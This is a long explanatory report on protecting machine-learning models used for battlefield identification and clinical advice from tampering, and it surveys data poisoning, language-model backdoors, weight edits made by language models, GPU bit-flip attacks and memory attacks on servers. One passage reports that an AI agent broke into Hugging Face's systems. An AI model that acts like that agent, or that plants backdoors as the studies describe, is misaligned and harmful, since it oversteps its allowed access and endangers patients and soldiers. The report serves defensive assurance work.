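# Assuring machine-learning models against tampering in military identification and clinical decision support

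## What a tampered model is and what assurance has to show

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that a training procedure has set, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Armed forces use such models for battlefield identification, which means deciding whether a detected object or person is friendly, hostile or neutral, and of what type. Hospitals use them for clinical decision support, which gives clinicians findings, warnings or recommendations about a particular patient. In both settings, someone has to decide whether to approve the model before it is used, and that decision relies heavily on tests. A tampered model is one whose behaviour someone has changed without authority, through its training data, its weights or the hardware that runs it. A competent attacker makes the change so that the model still passes those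 tests.

### Weights, and what a reviewer can see in them

Engineers call the learned numbers weights. An image classifier takes in pixels as numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with other weights. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, such as "tank" or "lorry". The code is short, and much the same code can run a tank classifier and a program that reads chest X-rays. The two differ mainly in their weights. Even GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, had 1.5 billion weights.

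To train a classifier, developers usually start with examples that people have labelled with the right answer. The training algorithm begins with arbitrary weights, measures how far the model's answers fall from the labels (the "loss"), adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and repeats. The aim is to find the weights *w* that minimise the average of loss(*f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*), *y*), where *x* is an example, *y* its label and *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) the model's answer. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and the procedure picks up anything in the examples that lowers the average loss, including material an attacker has planted.

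The developers then save the weights in a file and package it with settings, such as the score above which an alarm sounds, and code that rescales incoming images. They may also compress or compile the model for a particular chip. Testers run the package on examples held back from training and count the correct answers. If the results and the paperwork satisfy the people responsible, they accept that exact file and configuration as the approved version. In use, a processor loads the file into memory and computes an answer for each new input.

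Comparing two versions of a model shows which weights changed, but not whether the change was routine or malicious. If someone edits ordinary hospital software so that a maximum dose of 40 becomes 400, a reviewer who compares the versions can find the line, read it and ask why it changed. If someone changes one of a model's sixty million weights from 0.0132 to 0.0147, the reviewer can find that change too, but can't interpret it in isolation because its effect depends on the other weights and on the input. Legitimate retraining can change nearly every weight at once, so a long list of differences is not evidence of tampering either.

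Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares the problem with arms control. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could use neutron signatures to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. A model's weights give an outside party no comparable signal. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people can read, but have not yet produced findings that the whole field accepts.

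Even if the weights were easier to read, a reviewer would face a second obstacle. Verification normally means comparing a program's behaviour with a written specification. Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that a learned model's specification exists only implicitly, in the choice of data set and training objective. No document defines which arrangements of pixels count as a tank, so the reviewer has little to check the weights against.

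### Error, drift, crafted inputs and tampering

People often confuse four reasons why a model gives a wrong answer. These need different remedies, and an acceptance test detects some much better than others.

| Problem | What happened | Did someone intend it? | Did someone alter the model without authority? | Would repeating the acceptance test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The model learned imperfectly from limited data | No | No | Yes, if the test data include such cases |
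| Drift | Conditions moved away from the training data | No | No | Only with fresh data |
| Crafted input | Someone prepared an input to fool an unaltered model | Yes | No | Only if testers craft inputs as well |
| Tampering | Someone changed the model's behaviour | Yes | Yes | Usually not, if the behaviour waits for a signal |

Ordinary error is the 3 per cent of cases that a 97 per cent accurate classifier gets wrong. Kroll and Berzins add that the test score overstates the model's accuracy, since a finite data set cannot cover everything the model will encounter in a physical environment.

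Drift occurs when a vehicle classifier trained on summer photographs is used in snow, or when a hospital replaces its scanner. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a US defence paper, also counts models that keep learning in the field as a kind of internal drift. Such learning makes authorised changes to the model's weights.

An attacker can change a model's output without changing its weights. In an evasion attack, as defined in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the attacker modifies an input so that it still resembles the original but the model gives a different answer. Its examples include stop signs that a vision system misclassifies as speed-limit signs. Reloading the approved copy of a model fixes a file that was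 altered after approval, but it doesn't prevent evasion, which works on an unaltered model.

Tampering can happen during training, when the attacker controls some of the data or the weights, but it can also happen later. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on models that run on phones and similar devices, describes a method for inserting hidden behaviour into models that developers have already compiled and shipped.

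Backdoors are the most troubling kind of tampering for assurance. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition, the trigger, is met. For example, a classifier might recognise armoured vehicles correctly in every ordinary picture but report a hostile one as friendly when a particular panel pattern shows on its side. Similarly, an X-ray program might detect collapsed lungs reliably but report a normal chest when a small white square appears in the corner of the image. Two figures describe such a model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. A backdoored model could have a clean accuracy of 97 per cent, the same as an untampered model, and an attack success rate of 99 per cent, but a tester with only ordinary images would measure only the clean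 accuracy.

Vassilev and colleagues' definition requires the trigger to be uncommon in normal operation, because a common one would reduce everyday performance and make users suspicious. The trigger need not look artificial. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which closes a research programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, describes attacks in which the trigger is an ordinary feature of the scene, such as a red car or a person wearing glasses.

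The same programme found that error and tampering are harder to separate than the table suggests. Models learn false shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an adversary may be able to exploit such a "natural trojan" just like a planted one. An investigator may not be able to tell the two apart from the model's behaviour alone. The distinction still matters for the response because a shortcut calls for better training data, while a planted backdoor also means that someone had access they should not have had, and may still have it.

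### Assurance, and who grants permission

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has a required property. Kapusta and colleagues ask for grounds for sufficient confidence that an AI system, "while operating within its defined scope", will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. An assurance case sets out those grounds as a structured argument, with a top claim, the smaller claims that support it, and the evidence for each. The manufacturer or the military programme office normally writes the case. It is put to a decision-maker and does not itself give permission to use the system. Kroll and Berzins judged in 2022 that assurance cases for AI were still ad hoc.

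Certification and authorisation are formal decisions by a regulator or an independent certifier that a product meets its requirements or may go on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes these decisions for medical devices. It rules on several kinds of application, from the 510(k) notification for devices similar to ones already on the market to full premarket approval. Each hospital still decides whether to install a device the FDA has allowed on the market.

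In defence, a responsible official authorises the use of a system and accepts the remaining risk. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) defines acceptable risk, without a numerical threshold, as whatever risk the appropriate acceptance authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation".

That person usually receives several separate reviews, and all of them can miss tampering. Kapusta and colleagues sketch a case in which penetration testers examine familiar software weaknesses and a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. The robot passes both reviews, but neither group asks what a hostile input could make the model do. An assurance case can have the same gap. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), a catalogue of ways such arguments fail, gives the example of a claim that a system's configuration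 has been verified, which sabotage can invalidate.

### Random faults and chosen faults

Safety engineering, including the standard MIL-STD-882E, treats risk as a combination of a harm's severity and probability. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) reports that ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. This approach works well for physical parts because components age and radiation disrupts electronics regardless of anyone's intent, so past failure rates are a fair guide to future ones.

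Testers applying the same reasoning to a model might run 10,000 images and see no dangerous error. If those images are a random sample of what the model will encounter in use, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of dangerous errors is below about 3 in 10,000. But if the model has a backdoor whose trigger appears by chance in one image per million, the test has only about a 1 per cent chance of including a triggered image, so the model will almost certainly pass. An adversary can then put the trigger on every vehicle in a column, and the failure rate for those vehicles will be the attack success rate. The bound of 3 in 10,000 does not cover this case because it assumes that nobody is choosing the inputs.

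Tampering also makes redundancy less effective. Two sensors that fail independently, each once in 1,000 uses, will both fail once in a million uses. But if both run copies of the same tampered model and detect the same trigger, they are likely to fail together. Engineers call one fault that defeats several safeguards at once a common-cause failure. A software update that carries a tampered file to a whole fleet puts the same fault in every vehicle.

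Bruce Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001) distinguishes reliable programs from secure ones, using terms borrowed from a paper by Anderson and Roger Needham. A reliable program has to work despite the random faults of "Murphy's computer", while a secure program has to work on "Satan's computer", where an intelligent adversary causes the worst failure at the worst moment.

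Safety engineers stopped using failure rates for software long before machine learning arrived. Software does not wear out; it fails in the same way each time the same conditions recur. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives this as the reason existing safety standards set no probability targets for software. A passage of MIL-STD-882E, reproduced in the software-tool vendor LDRA's guide *MIL-STD-882E*, warns that the probability of a software function failing cannot be determined from historical data. Engineers instead weigh the severity of a failure against how much control the software has over the hardware, and the result determines how rigorous the design and testing must be.

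This helps less than one would hope, because much of the rigour consists of tracing code to written requirements, which a learned model mostly lacks, and because it aims at developers' honest mistakes. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences* takes the opposite approach and proposes a probability target for learned components, on the grounds that leftover faults are likely and that techniques exist for estimating how often operating conditions will trigger them. That seems sensible for ordinary errors, but with a backdoor, the attacker controls how often the fault is triggered.

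The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), states that neither historical data nor modelling can quantify the likelihood of a security incident. It recommends that manufacturers supplement the usual safety risk assessment with a security risk assessment based on exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a weakness. Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer may either assume the worst case and add matching controls or justify a lower rating. Manufacturers can still assess severity as before, because a missed collapsed lung does the same harm whatever caused the miss.

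Security evidence can also go out of date faster than safety evidence. Engineers expect a safety case to stay valid until the system or its use changes in a major way, as *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) notes, but a newly published attack can weaken a security argument even if the device hasn't changed.

### Is the running model the approved one, and was the approved one sound?

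Anyone deciding whether to use a model has to answer both of these, and evidence for one is almost no help with the other.

Verifying a model's identity means checking that the running model is the approved one, which doesn't require understanding its weights. A short digital fingerprint of the file reveals any change, and a digital signature ties that fingerprint to whoever approved it. Attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about what it has loaded, extends the check to the machine in use. *Sentry* (2025), a system for signing models and data sets, covers tampering at any point before the file enters the graphics processor's memory, whether in transit, on the user's storage or at a compromised download site. It assumes that the signers are secure.

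The check has to cover the surrounding code and hardware as well as the weights. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* cites an attack that succeeded against 81.56 per cent of 320 mobile apps by altering the code that prepares images, with no knowledge of the model. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) demonstrates backdoors that exploit tiny numerical differences between processors and activate only on selected devices. A file could therefore work correctly on the test laboratory's machine but incorrectly in the vehicle, even if every fingerprint matched.

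Showing that the approved model was sound is harder, because a poisoned file can still carry a valid signature. The evidence consists of provenance, which is the documented origin and history of the model and its data, and tests for hidden behaviour. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) states that buyers can easily verify simple properties of a finished model, but that a guarantee covering every input they care about is hard to obtain. The TrojAI programme concentrated on finished models because so many organisations acquire them without seeing the training data. Its teams developed detectors that worked in some settings but often failed when moved from one kind of AI to another. Reese and colleagues also report that nobody can yet remove a discovered backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. Replacing the model is therefore safer than repairing it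 wherever a trustworthy substitute exists.

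## Listing the ways a model's weights can be changed

A developer collects data and trains a model, another company may adapt it, a repository or update server stores it, and a processor loads it into memory. People can change the weights at each stage, but the access they need and the traces they leave depend on the stage. An early change passes into every later copy, whereas a change in memory disappears when the machine reloads a clean file.

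### Training data

Tampering through training data requires the least access. Someone who writes web pages, sells labelled images or annotates scans for a contractor can put material into a data set without having access to the model. Developers of large language models gather much of their text from the public web, so an attacker may need only a page that the collection software picks up and the filters let through.

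In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data to poison a model. If so, the largest models would be the hardest to poison. The team trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team trained three models for each configuration and varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, for a total of 72 models.

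One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), or 0.00016 per cent of the training text. More clean data therefore did little to weaken the attack. The team saw the same pattern in smaller experiments on fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples.

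The gibberish backdoor was easy to score, because the team could measure how unpredictable the text became once the trigger appeared. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and any user would notice it. The study shows that a few hundred documents can plant a behaviour that waits for a trigger, but not that so few would make a model report one type of vehicle as friendly, or recommend the wrong drug for one kind of patient, while it handles everything else properly. Anthropic noted that earlier researchers had found more complex behaviours harder to plant. The team also put the documents into the data set themselves, so they did not measure an attacker's chance of getting past a developer's filters. The main experiment did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a product.

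Researchers have studied images less at this scale, but Wang, Lu and Li (2026) include a small example as a baseline in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* They altered 5 per cent of an image classifier's 45,000 training pictures, adding a white patch in one corner. The classifier then labelled 94.58 per cent of patched test pictures "airplane", while its accuracy on unpatched pictures fell only from 91.96 to 90.67 per cent. They did not look for the smallest number of altered pictures that would work.

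Poisoned examples remain in the data set, so a developer who kept an exact copy can search it later with some idea of what to look for. If the developer discards the data, the best evidence of the poisoning is lost. Retraining on the same data is likely to plant the backdoor again.

### Fine-tuning and public repositories

Hospitals and military programme offices usually fine-tune an existing model, or pay a service to do so, rather than train a large one from scratch. Anyone who supplies examples for fine-tuning can poison them, and whoever runs the job can also alter the weights directly. Some services keep the finished weights on their own servers, so the customer has no file to fingerprint and can only examine the model's answers.

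Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model whose weights anyone can download. This required only a public data set and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the model inside a coding tool, it revealed a project's passwords and keys once its trigger appeared.

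In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, legitimate fine-tuning changed more than 99.99 per cent of the weights in a small language model, and a further round on poisoned data changed 99.84 per cent, so counting the changed weights could not show which round was poisoned. The useful traces of poisoning are outside the model, in the training examples and the records of the training job.

People who upload models to public repositories can also change the weights. Hugging Face, the best-known repository, lets users upload their own versions of other people's models. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), it lists more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Their uploaders adjusted the weights to stop the models refusing requests. They generally advertise the change, so users know what they are choosing, but altered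 copies are now so common that one with an undeclared change would hardly stand out.

Help Net Security reports that researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor in a language model by changing only about 0.02 per cent of its weights. Their attack, called BadEngram, targets the built-in memory that some recent language models use to retrieve learned information.

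Someone who downloads a model can compare the file with the original publisher's fingerprint or signature, if there is one. Microsoft and Nvidia advise organisations to record a missing signature as an open risk, according to Help Net Security's summary of their guidance. A matching signature rules out changes by a later uploader but not by the publisher.

### Files, storage and updates

A model file can do harm even if no one has altered its weights. Some older formats, including Python's "pickle", can carry instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file, so a malicious file may take over the machine that loads it. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent this by storing only numbers and their labels, but they do not protect against numbers that someone has already changed.

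Conversion is a less obvious problem. Engineers often compress a model to fit the chip in a vehicle or a scanner, which legitimately changes the file. Microsoft and Nvidia warn that compressing or merging models can weaken their built-in protections while leaving task performance intact. The converted file also no longer matches the publisher's fingerprint, so the organisation can't use that fingerprint to check whether someone added something during conversion. It needs a new fingerprint and new tests.

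After that the file sits in storage, where an attacker needs write access to change it. Repositories are attractive targets because one replaced file can reach everyone who downloads it afterwards. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*, OpenAI later traced the intrusion to two of its own models, which it had been running with lowered safety requirements in an internal test. An intruder who also had write access to the stored models could tamper with many organisations' software at once.

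The strongest attackers may be able to reach developers' own servers. RAND, an American research organisation, has a five-level scale for how well weights are protected against a range of attackers. Two people told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third level, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. Companies at that level can stop ordinary attacks but remain exposed to espionage by the most capable states. The concern there was theft, which requires only permission to read the weights file. Tampering requires permission to change it, so the rating is at best an indirect guide to that risk.

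#### Editing the stored weights directly

Write access to a model's weights used to be of limited value without expertise, because an attacker who wanted to put a backdoor into finished weights had to know which layer to change and how to calculate the change. In two studies from November 2026, researchers examined whether a general-purpose language model could do this work from a written instruction.

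In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek Flash, an inexpensive language model, to alter three small open models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights. They gave DeepSeek Flash several hundred labelled reviews of films or businesses. It could test and revise its changes, but it could not train the models. The altered models were supposed to call a positive review negative whenever a particular symbol stood alone at the end of the prompt, and to classify reviews normally otherwise.

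Over 18 runs, the average attack success rate was 99.2 per cent on the kind of review used for editing and 97.6 per cent on the other kind. Average scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following changed by at most 1.7 percentage points, though one edited model lost 6.25 points on a mathematics test. A run cost $1.74 on average and took 16.5 minutes.

The size of an edit was a poor guide to its effect. In one run, the editor changed 6,144 of a model's 1.24 billion weights. In another, it changed nearly all of the 22.5 million weights in one part of a model, but so slightly that a measure of their overall size changed by about half a per cent. Someone looking for unusual weights could easily miss either edit.

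Wang and colleagues set a harder task. Their five editors received the weights and an instruction, but no examples from the task and no chance to run the model they were altering. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets, with an attack success rate of 100 per cent on each:

| Target | Weights changed by GPT-6 Astra | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
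| Small network that reads handwritten digits | 6 | 94.99% | 94.99% |
| Image classifier | 83,407 | 91.96% | 90.53% |
| Language model that sorts news articles | 119,300 | 94.79% | 94.50% |

The other four editors were much less consistent. All of them succeeded on the digit reader, but none produced a working backdoor in the news model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did put one in the image classifier, but it also cut the classifier's clean accuracy to 69.47 per cent, which an ordinary acceptance test would catch.

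A version of the same DeepSeek model did far better in Liu and colleagues' study, probably because it could test its work there. Its first attempts in that study also had serious side effects, raising errors on near-copies of the trigger by 25 to 55 percentage points. It produced an average of 3.8 versions before submitting one. The studies used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

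Both teams worked with small models and simple classification, and neither had to break in to get the weights. Wang and colleagues also did not count how often an editing request fails. The results still weaken any argument that an attacker with write access would lack the skill to use it, and other researchers have made targeted edits to medical language models. A fingerprint of the weights would expose even the six-weight edit if someone recorded the fingerprint before the edit and kept it out of the attacker's reach.

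#### Insiders

Insiders may have the necessary access as part of their jobs. A data engineer can add training examples, and a machine-learning engineer can replace a saved copy of the weights partway through training. A release manager can sign the wrong file. Once the model is installed, a hospital administrator or a maintenance contractor can replace it.

A fingerprint check would catch a file swapped in by the administrator, but not one validly signed by the release manager. The remaining traces are login records, saved intermediate copies and the history of who approved each change. These are much less useful if the same insider can edit them.

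At least one case of sabotage is public. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. The company said its commercial models were unaffected. Disrupting a training run is cruder than planting a backdoor, but it requires similar access.

### Memory while the model runs

A model's weights can change in memory even when the file on disk is intact. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. If a program reads one row of memory often enough, charge can leak from a neighbouring row and flip a bit there. Engineers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

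In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. They found eight flips on an Nvidia A6000 workstation card and used four against five image classifiers.

The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. A common 16-bit format stores a number as one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits *e* and ten fraction bits *m*, and for ordinary values the number equals

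(−1)<sup>s</sup> × 2<sup>e − 15</sup> × (1 + *m*/1024).

For 0.5, the sign and fraction bits are zero and the exponent bits are 01110, or 14, which gives 2<sup>−1</sup>. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, and changes the number to 2<sup>15</sup>, which is 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead would change 0.5 only to about 0.5005.

The measurements fit this arithmetic. Two of the four flips were in the top exponent bit, and either one could reduce a classifier's accuracy from 80.26 per cent to below 0.1 per cent, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two were in fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Lin and colleagues tried 50 positions per model and reported the worst result, although eight attempts were usually enough.

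The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, with error correction switched off. Error correction stores extra bits so the hardware can repair a single flip. The team saw no flips on the two other cards they tested, an A100 and an RTX 3080. In response, Nvidia said in a July 2025 advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that the risk varies with the memory device, the platform and the system settings.

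*GPUHammer* demonstrated sabotage rather than a backdoor, since a classifier that gets everything wrong is useless and its users will probably notice. The next attack gave the intruder much more control.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the tables that determine which parts of GPU memory each program may use. This let an ordinary program read and write all of that memory. They then used this access to change a single instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The attack did not change the weights, so even re-reading every weight in memory would not have detected it.

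According to the University of Toronto article *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, the earlier attack mainly threatened shared cloud computers rather than individual home or office users. The newer attack, described in *GPUBreach*, could take control of the whole host computer, including a workstation with only one user. It still needed error correction to be off, but the team found two cloud providers that offered affected cards with it off by default.

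In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) induced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. With so many flips, several sometimes fall close enough together to defeat error correction, which was Nvidia's recommended defence. On an A6000 with error correction on, the team found 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it miscorrected without raising an alarm. They used both kinds to take control of the host after about four days of preparation, although the detected kind worked only if another memory protection was off.

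The *GPUThor* team demonstrated crashes and takeovers but did not demonstrate altered predictions. However, someone who controls the host can also rewrite the model it is running. The team found no bit flips on the newer cards they tested or on those with high-bandwidth memory, the type common in large data centres. The exact card and memory type therefore belong in the description of an approved system. The team informed Nvidia on 29 April 2026, and the company asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

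#### Eclypsium's demonstration

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker could change particular answers by altering a model in memory, without using Rowhammer. Its researchers used direct memory access, a normal feature that lets one device read and write another's memory. According to a CNN story carried by Scripps News, they tampered with weights remotely and greatly increased the probability a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

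The attacker generally has to be on a network that reaches one of two small computers attached to the server. One is a data processing unit (DPU), which takes over networking and security work from the main processor. The other is a baseboard management controller, which lets staff manage the server remotely. Certain security settings also have to be off. In a more technical conference talk on DPUs, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov demonstrated how to bypass the start-up protection on Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU and then attack the server's memory from it.

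Nvidia told CNN that it had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry did not already know about. It added that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness depends on how people configure and use them. Two outside hardware specialists found the work credible, and one described the attack as fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks.

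These positions are compatible. The route is familiar and an organisation can close it, but the approving official needs evidence that someone has done so on the actual servers. The two answers show that an intruder in the server's management hardware can change advice on war and health without changing the approved file. They do not establish how well the method would work as a hidden backdoor, because CNN's account gives no success rate and no results for the models' other answers.

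Tampering can also slow a model down, and a vehicle that detects a pedestrian one second late may not have time to brake. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that increase the work a model does for each answer, including some that use altered weights or flipped bits. The answer may stay correct, so a test that measures only accuracy can miss the change.

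| Route | Access needed | Persistence | Check that could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ability to publish, sell or label material that the developer collects | Stays in the weights; likely to return after retraining on the same data | Data provenance; search of the retained data; tests for hidden behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | Ability to supply examples or run the training job | Stays in the fine-tuned model and its copies | Review of the examples and job records; tests for hidden behaviour |
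| Public repository | An account that can upload a copy, or control of the publisher's account | Until the user replaces the file | Original publisher's fingerprint or signature, unless the attacker controls the publisher's account |
| File format or conversion | Ability to supply the file or run the conversion | Malicious code may remain after the model file is gone | File scan; number-only format; new tests after conversion |
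| Stored file or update | Write access to storage or to the update server | Until someone restores a clean copy | Comparison with the approved version's fingerprint |
| Insider | Legitimate access at any of these stages | Depends on the stage | Approval by a second person; records the insider cannot edit |
| Rowhammer | Ability to run a program on a GPU with vulnerable memory | Usually until reload; longer if the attacker controls the host | Memory-error counts; test inputs with known answers |
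| Server management hardware | Control of a DPU or management controller, with some protections off | Until reload, but the attacker can repeat it | Attestation of that hardware; audit of memory-access settings |

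## Tracing a tampered model to harm in battlefield identification

Changed weights do no harm until a person or a weapon acts on the model's answer. In battlefield identification, several steps come between the answer and the action. Some can stop a wrong answer, while others pass it on and make it look better supported than it is.

### From sensor to engagement

Suppose a drone is watching a road. Its camera or radar records the scene, and a detection model marks each object that might be a vehicle. A classifier gives each marked object a type, such as "tank" or "lorry", with a score between 0 and 1. Tracking software links the marks for one moving object across successive images into a track. It adds whatever else the force knows about the object, such as a reply from an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) transponder, a radio device that responds to a coded signal. Another program or a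 staff officer turns the tracks into a recommendation. Someone then decides whether to fire, and if they decide to, a weapon engages the target.

Real systems merge or skip some of these links. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that a loitering munition, a drone that crashes into its target, may switch between attacks that a human authorises and attacks that the AI carries out. In the second mode, no person checks the classifier's output before the munition explodes.

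| Link | What a tampered model could do | What people would see |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Nothing to the signal, but a physical trigger enters here as part of the scene | An ordinary picture |
| Detection | Leave a hostile vehicle unmarked | An empty road |
| Classification | Label a friendly or civilian vehicle hostile, or a hostile one friendly; lower or raise a score | A plausible label and score |
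| Track | Supply the same wrong label at every update | A steady, apparently well-supported identity |
| Recommendation | Put the wrong target first, drop the right one or misstate a report | A normal list or summary |
| Human decision | Give the operator false grounds for firing or for holding fire | A case that fits the rules |
| Engagement | Misdirect a weapon that recognises its own target | A strike on the wrong object |

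A missed detection is the hardest of these errors to correct because the screen shows nothing to question. Another sensor, or a soldier who can see the road, has to report the vehicle.

A lowered score can have the same effect without any wrong label. If the system raises an alarm only when the score for "hostile" exceeds 0.8, a drop from 0.9 to 0.7 prevents the alarm for a hostile vehicle even though "hostile" is still the model's top answer. An acceptance test that counts only top answers would record no error. Testers therefore have to run the model with the alarm threshold the unit will use and count the alarms.

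Tracking normally corrects a classifier's mistakes, and a backdoor differs most from ordinary error at this stage. Suppose a tracker adopts whichever label wins at least three of five pictures. If the classifier wrongly calls a friendly vehicle hostile in 3 per cent of pictures, independently each time, the tracker adopts the wrong label for about one in 3,900 vehicles. If the vehicle carries a trigger that works in 95 per cent of pictures, the tracker adopts the wrong label 99.9 per cent of the time, because the vote overrides the correct labels from the few pictures in which the backdoor fails.

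An attacker could instead make the model less accurate on all inputs, as *GPUHammer* did. Once operators switched the model off, the harm would come from having to work without it. That harm could be serious if the attacker timed the failure for an assault and the unit had stopped practising without the model.

Many classifiers identify only a vehicle's type, and someone else has to determine its allegiance. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that classifies a Soviet-era T-72 tank in coalition service as hostile with 89 per cent confidence, because the T-72s in its training data belonged to the enemy. The figure reflects how closely the tank matches past examples and does not guarantee that the classification is correct. An attacker who can change only the type label may still cause a strike on the wrong vehicle if the people who use that label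 treat certain types as hostile.

### Backdoors in radar classifiers

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from radio echoes collected as an aircraft or satellite moves. It works at night and through cloud, which makes it attractive for finding vehicles and ships. An attacker can hide a trigger in speckle, the grainy pattern that fills these pictures.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, tested backdoors in federated learning, in which organisations train one model together without sharing their images. Each participant trains a copy on its own data and sends its weight changes to a central server, which averages them and returns the result. This might appeal to allied forces with secret radar archives, but the server cannot inspect the data behind any participant's changes.

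The team simulated 200 rounds of training with ten participants. They used two public data sets: MSTAR, which shows ten types of vehicle, mostly military, and OpenSARShip, from which they used six types of ship. Malicious participants added a small bright trigger to some of their own pictures and gave them a label the attacker chose.

| | MSTAR (vehicles) | OpenSARShip (ships) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training pictures | 2,814 | 1,200 |
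| Test pictures | 2,503 | 2,483 |
| Clean accuracy, no attack | 94.97% | 92.81% |
| Clean accuracy, attack in every round | 86.74–92.09% | 85.98–90.93% |
| Attack success rate, ordinary averaging | 96.46–99.37% | 97.26–99.55% |
| Attack success rate, the team's own defence | 7.48–9.96% | 8.74–13.17% |

The accuracy figures under attack are for ordinary averaging, and they vary with the number of malicious participants, which ranged from one to five of the ten. The attack success figures vary with how unevenly the types of vehicle or ship were spread among the participants.

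These backdoors lowered clean accuracy by between 2 and 8 percentage points, which made them easier to notice than the best backdoors on ordinary photographs. Whether a tester would notice depends on the pass mark, because the tester has no untampered version of the model for comparison. In a separate series of experiments on MSTAR, one malicious participant achieved an attack success rate of 85.2 per cent and left clean accuracy at 92.81 per cent. That accuracy looks respectable for a difficult radar task, and a tester who required 90 per cent would have accepted the model. With three malicious participants, attack success rose to 98.6 per cent, but clean accuracy fell to 83.54 per cent and the model would have failed the same test.

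Two established defences discard or outvote unusual weight changes, but repeated attacks still succeeded between 57 and 77 per cent of the time against them on MSTAR. Hou and colleagues attribute this to speckle, which makes honest participants' changes vary so much that the defences misclassify some of them as attacks. Their own method checks for suspicious patterns across participants, trains the model on realistic radar noise and gives less weight to participants whose behaviour looks unhealthy. It did far better, though they chose the attacks they tested it on, and an attacker who knew the method might succeed more often.

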